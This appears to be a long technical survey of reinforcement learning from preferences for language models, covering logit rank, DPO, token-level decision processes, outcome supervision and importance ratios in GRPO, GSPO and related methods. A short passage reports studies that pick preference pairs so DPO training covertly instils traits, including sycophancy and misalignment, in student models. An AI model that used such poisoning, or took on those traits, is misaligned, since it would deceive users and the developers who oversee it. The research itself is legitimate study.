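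A model with a tiny state can still produce text that is very hard to learn from. For example, a model could write 500 random bits and then one more bit that records whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd, but is wrong 10% of the time. The model only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so its logit rank is at most 2. Someone who sees only the finished strings has to find the secret positions among 2^500 possible sets. This is the noisy parity problem, which cryptographers commonly assume no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Low logit rank guarantees that features exist but doesn't identify them, whereas the theory of linear rewards assumes they are known.

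The problem is easy if the learner can query the model's logits after any text. It can flip one bit at a time and check whether the prediction for the last bit changes. Golowich and colleagues prove that a learner with such queries can learn any model of exact low logit rank in polynomial time. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends this result to models whose logits match a rank-d matrix to within ε on average, for histories and futures drawn independently from the model.

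The algorithm uses a set of basis histories and a set of test futures to predict the model's logits. It then checks its predictions on newly sampled futures. If a prediction fails, the algorithm adds that future to the test set and starts again. In d dimensions, predictions can fail only about d times for each position in the text, by an argument also used in the theory of linear bandits. The algorithm ends with a distribution whose distance from the original is at most a polynomial in ε, d, the vocabulary size and the text length.

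This bound is useful only if ε is as small as 1/d^C for some large constant C. Golowich and colleagues measured the error for OLMo2-1b and found that it fell only as 1/d^0.1, so halving it took about 1,000 times the rank. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a small model trained on children's stories. With rank 4,000, it produced readable sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

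Closing this gap would not solve the problem of learning from preferences. The theorem is about copying a model whose logits the learner can query. Developers can already query the reference model's logits, but they don't know the true reward, and raters can't supply the ideal policy's logits.

### What would make the reward linear

Low logit rank describes how likely a model is to write each text, and people may prefer the less likely one. To connect the two, we can use the identity behind DPO, which writes the true reward as β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. By itself this assumes nothing about the reward, since every reward has an optimal policy π*. But suppose that π* and π_ref both have rank d in the simplified sense. Then

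r*(x, y) ≈ β⟨φ*(x), ψ*(y)⟩ − β⟨φ_ref(x), ψ_ref(y)⟩ + (a constant for the prompt).

Apart from the constants, a matrix of rewards with prompts as rows and responses as columns would have rank at most 2d.

This is a strong assumption for questions with one right answer. Suppose 100,000 arithmetic problems have different answers, and the right answer to each gets a reward of 1 and all others 0. The reward matrix has a single 1 in each row, always in a different column, so its rank is 100,000. The prompt constants can lower this by at most one, so if the reference model has rank 10,000, the optimal policy has rank at least 89,999. Average error would be a poor test of the assumption, because predicting a reward of 0 everywhere is wrong for only one entry in 100,000.

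Even a low-rank reward matrix falls short of linear realizability, which requires a known feature map and a single weight vector for all prompts. A different arrangement of the matrix comes closer. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, use system prompts, general instructions such as "always answer in Spanish", as the rows, and pairs of prompt and response as the columns. Their hypothesis is

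log Pr(y | x, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(x, y)⟩

for every system prompt s, with d around 10,000. In lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, add that fine-tuning hardly changes ψ and mainly moves the vector that φ assigns to the empty system prompt. If the optimal policy differs from the reference model only by such a move, v, then

r*(x, y) ≈ β⟨v, ψ(x, y)⟩ + (a constant for the prompt).

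The constant cancels in comparisons, so this is a linear reward with weights βv. The learner would still need to be able to compute ψ. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the learner knows the features.

Other researchers directly assume that people's preferences have low rank. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) models the reward as bilinear, with a low-rank parameter matrix. *LoRe* (2025) assumes that users differ in how they weight a few basic reward functions. Measurements of a language model's logits don't support either assumption, because they contain no information about what users want.

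### Indirect tests

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested their hypothesis by using it to select training data. For a system prompt s and a pair with preferred response y_w and other response y_l, they compute

[log Pr(y_w | x, s) − log Pr(y_l | x, s)] − [log Pr(y_w | x) − log Pr(y_l | x)].

With β = 1, this score is the reward difference in DPO when the policy is the model with the system prompt and the reference is the same model without it. Aden-Ali and colleagues pick the highest-scoring pairs from an ordinary preference dataset and train a student model on them without the system prompt. A student trained on pairs selected using a system prompt that asks for Spanish answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. They found that such effects carry over between model families.

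*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same score to select pairs for sycophancy or misalignment, and cut responses to 20 tokens. After DPO training on these pairs, every student model showed more of the chosen trait than it did before training or after training on random pairs.

These results suggest that preferences on unrelated prompts can push a model in a common direction, as a single vector v would require. They don't show that the log-ratio is close to linear, since many small pushes could also add up in a model that was only roughly linear. The system prompt, rather than a person, determined the reward the researchers were trying to instil.

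Nobody seems to have tested directly whether human preferences are linear in ψ. A test could start with several thousand varied system prompts, chosen before anyone looks at the preferences. For each system prompt s, log Pr(y | x, s) − log Pr(y | x) would be one feature of the response y. One could then fit a logistic regression to some of the comparisons and check how well it predicts the rest, including pairs in which one changed word reverses the meaning.

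A good average fit would not solve the problem of misspecification, because the guaranteed bound on the loss grows with ε√d, where ε is the largest error and d is the number of features. The average error measured for OLMo2-1b fell as d^(−0.1). If ε fell at the same rate, ε√d would grow as d^0.4, and adding features would make the bound worse.

DPO has a related weakness. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy with only one adjustable parameter. This policy's log-ratios cannot represent the true reward. Depending on how often people compare each pair, DPO can favour the second-best response, even though the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

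## Text generation as a series of token decisions

Many researchers describe text generation as a long series of small decisions, because a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens at each step rather than among 10^2500 responses at once. This description is accurate and helps in designing algorithms, but it doesn't by itself make learning from ratings of whole responses easier.

### The token-level decision process

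The framework is the Markov decision process, in which a learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets it out for text as follows:

- The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, s_t = (x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).
- The action is the next token, y_t.
- The next state is the old state with that token appended.
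- The reward is 0 for every token except the end token, which earns the reward of the finished response.

When a language model adds a token to a text, the new state is the old text followed by that token. The transitions between states are therefore known in advance and involve no chance, whereas a robot has to find out by trial what its movements do.

The states also form a tree. Once two responses differ in one token, they never reach the same state again, even if all their later tokens are the same. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (Siboni, 2026) contrasts this with a robot arm, which can reach the same joint position by many different movements.

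Much of the theory of decision processes relies on different paths leading to the same state. Suppose a learner takes ten steps along a line, each to the left or right. There are 1,024 possible paths but only 55 combinations of time and position at which it has to decide, and whatever it learns about one of them helps on every path through it. If it instead writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of two, there are again 1,024 possible sequences, but it can face 1,023 different states, because each prefix is a separate state.

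### Why this is still a bandit problem

Multiplying a model's token probabilities gives the probability of each response, and any distribution over responses can be split into token probabilities. Treating a response as one action or as a series of token decisions therefore allows the same policies, with the same expected rewards. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the KL penalty is also the same, because the KL divergence between two models' responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

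The learner also gets the same information as in a bandit problem. Between the first token and the last, it observes nothing it couldn't have worked out beforehand, and then it receives one reward. Any token-level algorithm is therefore a bandit algorithm with the same regret, and the lower bounds for bandits apply to it. This is why Shin and colleagues needed an extra assumption, DDMC.

The token-level description can still help with computation. The formula for the optimal policy contains Z(x), a sum over all responses. Given the value of every state, sampling from the optimal policy would require a sum over only 100,000 tokens at each step. Estimating those values is then the hard part, but a neural network can learn to approximate them.

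Values also help with credit assignment, which means working out which choices made a response good or bad. If a solution's value is high before the fourth line and low after it, the learner can concentrate on that line. This lets the learner make better use of the rater's feedback without needing more of it.

A network can also apply what it learns from one prefix to another. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5", which are different states with the same mathematical content. If a network gives them similar values, experience with one helps with the other. This transfer depends on an assumption about values, much like the earlier assumptions that rewards are smooth or linear, and doesn't follow from choosing tokens one at a time.

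### A three-token example

In the earlier example, "Arsenic is ___ ___", the response consists of "very" or "not", then "toxic" or "safe", then the end token. A true sentence receives a reward of 1 and a false one receives 0.

Let V(s) be the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty, that a policy can achieve from state s onwards. Let Q(s, z) be the same quantity after adding token z. For the end token, Q is the reward of the response. For any other token, it is the value of the next state. In the notation used here, the formulas that Brown and colleagues give are

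V(s) = β log Σ_z π_ref(z|s)·exp(Q(s, z)/β),

π*(z|s) = π_ref(z|s)·exp((Q(s, z) − V(s))/β).

We can work backwards from the finished sentences. Let β be 0.5, and suppose that after "very" the reference model writes "toxic" with probability 0.8. Then V("very") = 0.5·log(0.8·e² + 0.2) ≈ 0.905. The other values follow in the same way:

| Text so far | V | Next token | Probability under π_ref | Q | Q − V | Probability under π* |
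|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.838 | very | 0.6 | 0.905 | 0.067 | 0.686 |
| (nothing) | 0.838 | not | 0.4 | 0.717 | −0.121 | 0.314 |
| very | 0.905 | toxic | 0.8 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.967 |
| very | 0.905 | safe | 0.2 | 0 | −0.905 | 0.033 |
| not | 0.717 | toxic | 0.5 | 0 | −0.717 | 0.119 |
| not | 0.717 | safe | 0.5 | 1 | 0.283 | 0.881 |

After two words only the end token can follow, so V and Q both equal the reward.

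The optimal policy writes "very toxic" with probability 0.686 · 0.967 ≈ 0.664. The formula for whole responses gives the same answer, 0.48·e²/Z with Z ≈ 5.34. Unlike fixed word scores, Q can be 1 for "toxic" after "very" and 0 after "not". But Q has exponentially many unknowns, as does any score that depends on all the earlier text.

### DPO's log-ratios as advantages

The quantity Q(s, z) − V(s) is the advantage of token z. It measures how much better or worse the prospects are after that token than they were before it. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

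β log(π*(z|s)/π_ref(z|s)) = Q(s, z) − V(s).

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this relationship to derive DPO again from token decisions. Suppose that any token can earn a reward r(s, z), and write s′ for the next state. Then Q(s, z) = r(s, z) + V(s′), so each log-ratio equals r(s, z) + V(s′) − V(s). When we add these up over a response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

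Σ_t β log(π*(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)) = Σ_t r(s_t, y_t) − V(x).

V(x), the value of the prompt before any response, equals β log Z(x). It is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels and leaves the usual DPO loss. The resulting model therefore gives every token a score, even though DPO trains on comparisons of whole responses.

Rafailov and colleagues tried this with an older model, Pythia 2.8B, that they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. In the summary of a post about a 38k job offer, they changed the offer to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The scores of the altered tokens fell, while those of the other tokens changed little. They describe this as qualitative evidence.

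The result also connects DPO with search. Since the log-ratios add up to the reward, searching for text that is probable under the trained model amounts to searching for text that has a high reward and is also plausible under the reference model. Keeping the five most promising partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell.

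### Why the scores don't show which token people disliked

In the arsenic example, "not safe" is a perfect response, but its first token has an advantage of −0.121. The advantage is negative because the reference model follows "not" with the wrong word half the time, rather than because people disliked the word "not". If the reference model always finished the sentence correctly, every state it could reach would have value 1 and both first words would have advantage 0, although people's preferences would be the same.

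More generally, take any function Φ of the state that is zero for finished responses, and define new token rewards

r′(s, z) = r(s, z) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The total for every response to a prompt then changes by the same amount, −Φ(x). This leaves the probability of every comparison unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish r from r′. One may put the whole penalty for a false summary on "250k", and another on the final full stop. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratios belong to the same family.

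This ambiguity is harmless for training because all these rewards have the same optimal policy. It matters when someone highlights the low-scoring tokens and presents them as the part that readers objected to, because identifying that part would require asking the readers.

Low scores are also common because the log-ratio, averaged over tokens drawn from the reference model, is −β·KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. After "not", for example, the average is 0.5·0.283 − 0.5·0.717 = −0.217. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO can make even the preferred responses in its data less probable. A falling score may therefore mean only that the token was typical of the reference model.

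### Is it reinforcement learning in name only?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that the token-level process is degenerate. Their main target is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token in response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

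Samineni and colleagues conclude that GRPO amounts to filtered supervised fine-tuning, where a model writes answers, a program checks them, and the model trains on its own checked answers. Their premises are that states are just records of past actions and that training spreads the final reward evenly over the tokens.

The first premise is true for a single response, and it makes the problem a contextual bandit. But we can describe almost any task this way. If we record the state of a Rubik's cube as the list of turns so far, different sequences of turns never lead to the same state, but solving the cube still takes planning. This description hides the fact that many sequences lead to the same position of the cube. Likewise, describing text as a tree of prefixes doesn't show that text has no structure for a learner to use.

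The second premise describes GRPO rather than the decision process. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to predict values, so it can give different advantages to tokens in the same response. An even split of credit can also be correct on average. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean from each response's reward gives an unbiased gradient if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. This result is for basic policy-gradient updates, without GRPO's rescaling and clipping. If a token makes no difference to success, training raises its probability in good responses and lowers it in bad ones, and over many samples these changes cancel. An even split therefore adds noise, but the model can still learn which tokens matter.

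Samineni and colleagues get from GRPO to supervised training by dropping the KL penalty, assuming that GRPO's limit on the size of updates never applies, and using rewards of 0 or 1. The remaining objective raises the probability of tokens in correct answers and lowers it in wrong ones. The derivation is sound, but the result differs from ordinary filtered fine-tuning, which discards wrong answers. A method that samples from the current model and also learns from its wrong answers is close to the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, applied to a bandit. The equivalence doesn't settle whether to call the method supervised training or reinforcement learning.

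In their experiments, the methods often performed about equally well. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% with GRPO, 91.8% with PPO and 91.5% with supervised training on both correct and wrong answers, so PPO's critic did not improve accuracy. The methods differed more on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. An older model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 71.4% with GRPO, 65.9% with supervised training on both kinds of answer, and 53.6% with supervised training on correct answers alone. For a model a third of that size, training on correct answers alone worked best.

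Samineni and colleagues also attribute the growing length of answers during training to the even split. GRPO divides each response's advantage by its length, so each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer. In their Countdown runs, wrong answers became much longer under GRPO, but not when they trained on correct answers alone. This supports their explanation, but a variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by length without changing the decision process.

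Finally, they suggest that such training may only refine abilities the pretrained model already has. This doesn't follow from the equivalence with a bandit. The model samples from a new distribution after every update, and many small updates can make an extremely unlikely response common.

### What token-level rewards would add

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) claims that the token-level view makes learning far more efficient. Let A be the vocabulary size and H the response length. According to the paper, finding the best response takes A^H trials if the learner sees one reward per response, but at most A^min(ξ+1, H) if it sees a reward for each token. Here ξ is a number for which the paper assumes that a strong language model gives some response a probability of at least A^(−ξ).

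In this result, the reward for each token is log π*(z|s), the logarithm of the probability that the strong model gives it. This reward is never positive, so the total never rises as the text grows. Once the probability of the text so far is below A^(−ξ), no continuation can be the best response, and the learner can discard them all. With two possible tokens at each of three positions and ξ = 1, the learner needs at most four trials instead of eight.

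More realistically, suppose the best response has 500 tokens with an average probability of about 0.9. Its total probability is about 10^(−23), and with a vocabulary of 100,000 the bound is about 10^28 trials. That is still too many trials to run, but far fewer than 10^2500.

The whole gain comes from showing the learner a reward for every token and from knowing that this reward is never positive. People who compare two answers provide neither. If the learner sees only the total reward, the A^H scaling returns, even if it chooses tokens one at a time. Because the result compares two kinds of feedback, it doesn't favour either description of the same feedback.

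Zhong and colleagues also prove a bound for learning from comparisons when token rewards are linear in known features. This bound depends on the data only through features summed over whole responses, so the setup is very close to the linear bandit of Zhu and colleagues, with φ(x, y) equal to the sum of the token features.

Their practical method, reinforced token optimization (RTO), first trains a model with DPO. It then runs PPO with that model's log-ratios as token rewards and adds a score for the whole response at the end. In experiments with Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, RTO had a length-corrected score of 27.0 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.5 for ordinary PPO. It matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data. The log-ratios are learned from the same kind of comparisons as an ordinary reward model, so they contain no extra human judgements about individual tokens. The gain probably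 comes from better credit assignment, although the two methods also used different reward models.

### One verdict or many

Feedback on the finished result is called outcome supervision, and feedback on each step is called process supervision. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data in the number of steps H, as long as the data cover the relevant states and actions. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals. With n responses and a finite class of candidate reward functions, its error in estimating the value of a policy π is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

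H^(3/2)·√(C·log(N/δ)/n),

where N is the number of candidates. C is the coverage condition. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often π takes that action in that state and how often the policy that produced the data does.

It is surprising that C is enough, because errors in the step rewards could cancel in the observed sequences but add up in the ones that π prefers. The proof rules this out by using states where paths meet. Suppose a town has two roads in and two roads out, and we have estimated the length of each road from the totals of whole trips. If the estimated totals for all four possible trips are nearly correct, the errors on the two roads in must be nearly equal, and so must the errors on the two roads out. The estimated totals will therefore still be nearly correct for a traveller who uses the roads in different proportions. Jia, Rakhlin and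 Xie extend this argument to H steps and show that moving from the data policy to π multiplies the average squared error in the total by at most about H³·C, apart from logarithmic factors.

In text generation, only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. The state at the last token contains the whole response, so C is at least as large as the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any complete response. If π makes each of 500 tokens 10% more probable than the other policy does, this ratio is about 5 × 10^20. The paper acknowledges that its coverage condition reduces to coverage of whole sequences when a language model appends tokens. The theorem remains true for text, but with C this large it doesn't guarantee that outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels.

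Even with good coverage, the number of sequences needed can be large, though it is polynomial. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie show that getting within ε of the best total reward over H steps takes on the order of H⁴/ε² sequences when each step's reward is between 0 and 1. For an average loss of 0.1 per step (ε = 0.1H), this is 100·H², or 25 million sequences for 500 steps, ignoring constants.

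Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of 2^H sequences when success requires every step to be right, as in a mathematical proof, even if C is a small constant and nothing is random. For example, trying random settings on a lock with 30 switches soon reveals the combination if we are told each time how many switches are in the right position, but we need about a billion settings if we learn only whether the lock opens. The data cover each switch equally well in both cases, with C = 2.

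*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for learners that collect their own data. Outcomes are almost as good as step rewards when some distribution covers all the relevant states well. Without that condition, some problems with d-dimensional features are feasible to learn with step rewards but take exponentially many attempts in d with outcomes alone.

When a program can check the final answer, developers often estimate step rewards by sampling many continuations from a prefix and counting how many succeed. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that the advantage of any policy is a valid step reward, because maximising the total advantage is equivalent to maximising the original reward. Adding up success rates can fail because a response can score highly on its planning steps and still get the answer wrong. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem with summed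 step scores. Advantages avoid this because they reward a step only if it raises the chance of success.

### How far back an outcome can reach

One could bring the towns back by treating prefixes with the same content as one state. Emadi studies processes of this kind and finds that merging states can also destroy information. Suppose a learner wants to know whether step t was good or bad, and sees only whether each of n attempts succeeded. Then it needs at least

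n ≥ (1 − ε)²/(η^(H−t)·Δ²)

attempts. Here Δ² measures how far apart the states after a good and a bad step are, η is the largest share of this difference that can survive each later step, and ε is the sum of the two error probabilities. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million attempts, the learner can judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, this "critical horizon" shrinks to 32.

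This doesn't contradict the result of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie. Emadi explains that coverage in these processes gets exponentially worse as H grows, so the condition for their result doesn't hold.

The bound also assumes that later steps blur the difference. If a wrong digit in line 2 always leads to a wrong answer, and a right digit to a right answer, η is 1 and the outcome remains informative at any distance. When later steps blur the difference, an early step also has little effect on success. In the example with η = 0.9, a step 110 steps before the end can change the success rate by at most about 0.05 percentage points. A learner that can't detect such a step's effect loses little for now, though the step may matter more once the model gets better at the later steps.

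Emadi's bound also applies only to tests that ignore the text between step t and the outcome. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each step switches it from one to the other 2.6% of the time, which gives η ≈ 0.9. A learner that could identify the two conditions from the text could estimate each switching rate separately and combine the estimates, instead of having to detect a tiny difference in final success. But it would need a way to group prefixes by condition, which the token-level process doesn't provide.

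### When the environment answers

An agent that books train tickets sends a request to a search tool, reads the reply and writes again. The reply may be "two seats left" or "sold out", and no fixed sequence of the agent's tokens is right in both cases. The states still form a tree, as Siboni notes, because the context records whatever the tool returned. But the tool now supplies some of the tokens in the context, so choosing a response is no longer the same as choosing a path through the tree.

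The bandit description holds only if each arm is a complete plan, with a response to every possible reply. With three possible first messages, four replies and three second messages, there are nine fixed scripts but 3·3⁴ = 243 plans. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026) treats whole plans as arms, but it evaluates them from the last decisions back to the first, using a tree structure that a one-step bandit doesn't have.

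Dialogue has the same structure, with a person in place of the tool. A clarifying question may be a disappointing answer but lead to a much better one in the next turn. Rewarding each response separately would discourage such questions.

DPO's derivation also fails here. When the next state is partly random, Q(s, z) contains the average value of the next state, and the intermediate values no longer cancel. Zhong and colleagues write out the extra term:

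Σ β log(π*/π_ref) = (total reward) − V(x) + Σ (E[V(s′)] − V(s′)).

The last sum measures luck. Suppose the agent sends the only sensible request, and the tool finds a seat half the time. The conversation earns a reward of 1 if the tool finds a seat and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the conversation with a seat 73% of the time. But the optimal policy and the reference model behave identically, so both conversations have a log-ratio of 0, and DPO predicts a preference of 50%. To fit the preferences, DPO would have to credit the agent's tokens for the available seat, for instance by making "Your ticket is booked" more probable and an honest "There are no seats" less probable.

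Hu and colleagues find a related problem in methods that compare each response with the group mean. For a single response, the mean estimates V(x), which is the right baseline. After the tool has replied "sold out", the right baseline is the lower value of the new state, so an agent that responds well to that reply still looks worse than average when compared with the group mean. They prove that PPO-style updates with a group mean are guaranteed to improve the policy only in the bandit case, where the whole response is one action, and only without dividing by the group's standard deviation. PPO with a perfect critic keeps its guarantee over several turns, but such a critic is not available in practice.

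SeeUPO treats each turn as a separate bandit and updates the last turn first, so that earlier turns train against later ones that have already improved. In tests with Qwen3-14B on AppWorld and BFCL v4, two benchmarks for agents that use tools, its average success rate was 60.8%, a relative improvement of 43% to 55% over the comparison methods. Updating the turns from last to first also worked better than the other orders tested, as the theory predicts.

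## The unit of action in training updates

SeeUPO treats each turn as an action, GRPO gives a whole response one advantage, and PPO can give every token its own. All of these algorithms train the same network, which writes one token at a time, so the choice of unit is mostly a matter of description when the model has just written the responses. The choice matters more when the responses come from an older version of the model.

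### Fresh samples

Training tries to raise J, the average reward R(x, y) of the responses the model writes. The gradient of J is the direction in which to change the parameters so that J rises fastest. If the whole response is one action, the gradient is

∇J = E[R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)].

In practice, one samples some responses and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. But log π(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so

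∇log π(y|x) = Σ_t ∇log π(y_t|s_t),

where s_t is again the text so far. Substituting this into the first formula gives the gradient for the token-level process with one reward at the end. The two updates are identical.

A token-level method can also subtract a different baseline at each token, such as a critic's estimate of the final reward given the text so far. A baseline that depends only on the text before the token changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average.

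### Samples from an older model

Generating long responses is slow, so developers usually make several updates with each batch. By the last update, the model differs from the one that generated the responses. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating responses while others update the model, so a response may be several updates old when the model learns from it. Developers also tend to use different software for generation and training, and the two programs can compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

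The standard correction weights each response by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old model that wrote it. If the old model wrote a response 10% of the time and the current one would write it 20%, the response counts double. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios r_t for its tokens. If every r_t is 1.001, the product is 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000 tokens, so one long response could outweigh the rest of the batch.

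PPO and GRPO instead weight each token by its own r_t. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, derive this as an approximation to the whole-response objective. Write r_t = 1 + δ_t, where δ_t is small. Then

Π_t (1 + δ_t) = 1 + Σ_t δ_t + (products of two or more δs) ≈ 1 + Σ_t δ_t.

Because δ_t is r_t − 1, the right-hand side is Σ_t r_t plus a constant for each response. Replacing the whole-response ratio with this sum and taking the gradient gives

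∇J ≈ E[R(x, y) · Σ_t r_t ∇log π(y_t|s_t)],

where the average is over responses from the old model. A token-level update can therefore pursue a reward for the whole response, as long as the model has barely changed.

If each token has a ratio of 1.001, the first-order approximation gives 2 for a 1,000-token response, compared with the exact value of 2.7. For 10,000 tokens, it gives 11, compared with 22,000. The approximation drops a term of 0.000001 for every pair of tokens, and 10,000 tokens form about 50 million pairs, so the pair terms alone would add 50. Training uses the gradient, where the gap is larger. For the 1,000-token response, the exact gradient gives every token a weight of 2.7, while the approximation gives it 1.001.

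Real token ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, measured the logarithm of the whole-response ratio for 217,454 responses from a training run. Its standard deviation was about 0.0304·√n for a response of n tokens. One standard deviation is thus a factor of 2.6 at 1,000 tokens and 21 at 10,000. If the logarithm followed a normal distribution exactly, a batch of 1,000-token responses with these weights would be worth about 40% as many fresh ones. A batch of 10,000-token responses would be worth about a ten-thousandth as many. (The measured distribution was close to normal but had somewhat heavier tails.)

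### Bias and noise

The whole-response ratio gives the right gradient on average but is very noisy. Token ratios are much less noisy but biased, because they correct for the choice of each token but not for how often the text before it occurs. Suppose the old model began 5% of its solutions with a table, and the current model does so 50% of the time. The token that starts the table gets a weight of 10. If the two models continue in the same way from there, every later token gets a weight of 1, so those tokens count in the update as if only 5% of solutions began with a table.

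*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* describes the two kinds of ratio as unbiased for different objectives. The whole-response ratio gives the gradient of J, while token ratios give the gradient of a surrogate that scores the current model's token choices after partial responses that the old model wrote. A small enough step that improves the surrogate also produces a model better than the old one. But if the current model is already better than the old model, the same step could make the current model worse.

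Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, give a limit on how far the surrogate L can be from J. Let ε_t be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions at position t, meaning the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any set of tokens. Let A be the largest possible advantage. Then

|J − L| ≤ 2A · (Σ_t ε_t)².

The sum is squared because an error requires the models both to be likely to have written different text up to some point and to choose differently after it. With A = 1 and ε_t = 0.0001 throughout, the bound is 0.02 for 1,000 tokens. For 10,000 tokens it is 2, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound is a worst case over all possible texts, so the actual error may be much smaller.

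### GSPO's compromise

In July 2025 the Qwen team proposed a ratio for the whole response that doesn't explode. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, or GSPO, replaced GRPO's token ratios with

s = (π(y|x)/π_old(y|x))^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so if they are all 1.001, s is 1.001 at any length.

GSPO also changes the unit of clipping. PPO and GRPO ignore a token's contribution once the token's ratio has moved too far in the direction the update favours, for example above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage. GSPO applies the same kind of limit to s, so it keeps or ignores the whole response.

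Averaging limits the effect of a few extreme token ratios. A token ratio of 3 in a 1,000-token response multiplies s by only 1.001. Extreme ratios are common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks and may pick different ones after an update. The GSPO paper reports notably more stable training for these models.

However, s is not an exact importance weight. Suppose the old model wrote each of two 100-token responses, A and B, half the time, and the current model writes A 80% of the time and B 20%. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, so the current model's average reward is 0.8. The exact weights are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and they give the correct average, 0.5 · 1.6 = 0.8. GSPO's weights are 1.6^(1/100) ≈ 1.005 and 0.4^(1/100) ≈ 0.991, which give 0.502, almost the same as the 0.5 that results from no correction.

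GSPO may work mainly because it ignores responses whose probability has changed too much. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO-style training with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the two learning curves mostly overlapped. This result is preliminary and comes from one model, but it fits what we would expect from the example.

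Sharing one ratio also obscures which tokens deserve credit, according to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026). Some researchers have tried units between single tokens and whole sequences, such as parts of sentences in *SSPO* (2025) and segments with boundaries set by the model's uncertainty in *HISPO* (2026).

### Limits that depend on length

A fixed limit on the whole-response ratio removes long responses more often than short ones, because the spread of the log-ratio grows with √n. GSPO divides the log-ratio by n, so the spread shrinks as 1/√n and a fixed limit removes short responses more often. Mao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in training. Their method, FSPO, keeps the full ratio but lets the limit on its logarithm grow with √n, so the limit removes about the same share of responses at every length.

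They trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with each method. These are the average scores on three benchmarks at the end of training:

| Ratio and limit | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Token ratios (GRPO) | 26.4 | 47.1 |
| Whole-response ratio, fixed limit | 28.4 | 46.1 |
| Length-normalized ratio (GSPO) | 28.2 | 46.8 |
| Whole-response ratio, limit grows with √n (FSPO) | 29.2 | 49.0 |

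Token ratios ranked last for the small model but second for the larger one. For the larger model, changing the limit on the whole-response ratio made more difference than switching between token and whole-response ratios.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, use a ratio that lies between the two. For token t, they multiply the ratios of tokens 1 to t and leave out the later ones. In the table example, every token after the table begins then has a weight of about 10, as it should. The ratios of later tokens average 1 whatever has come before, so including them would only add noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased gradient if each token has its true advantage. But their method, CTPO, bases every token's advantage on the final reward, which depends partly on how the old model finished the response, so the proof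 doesn't fully cover it.

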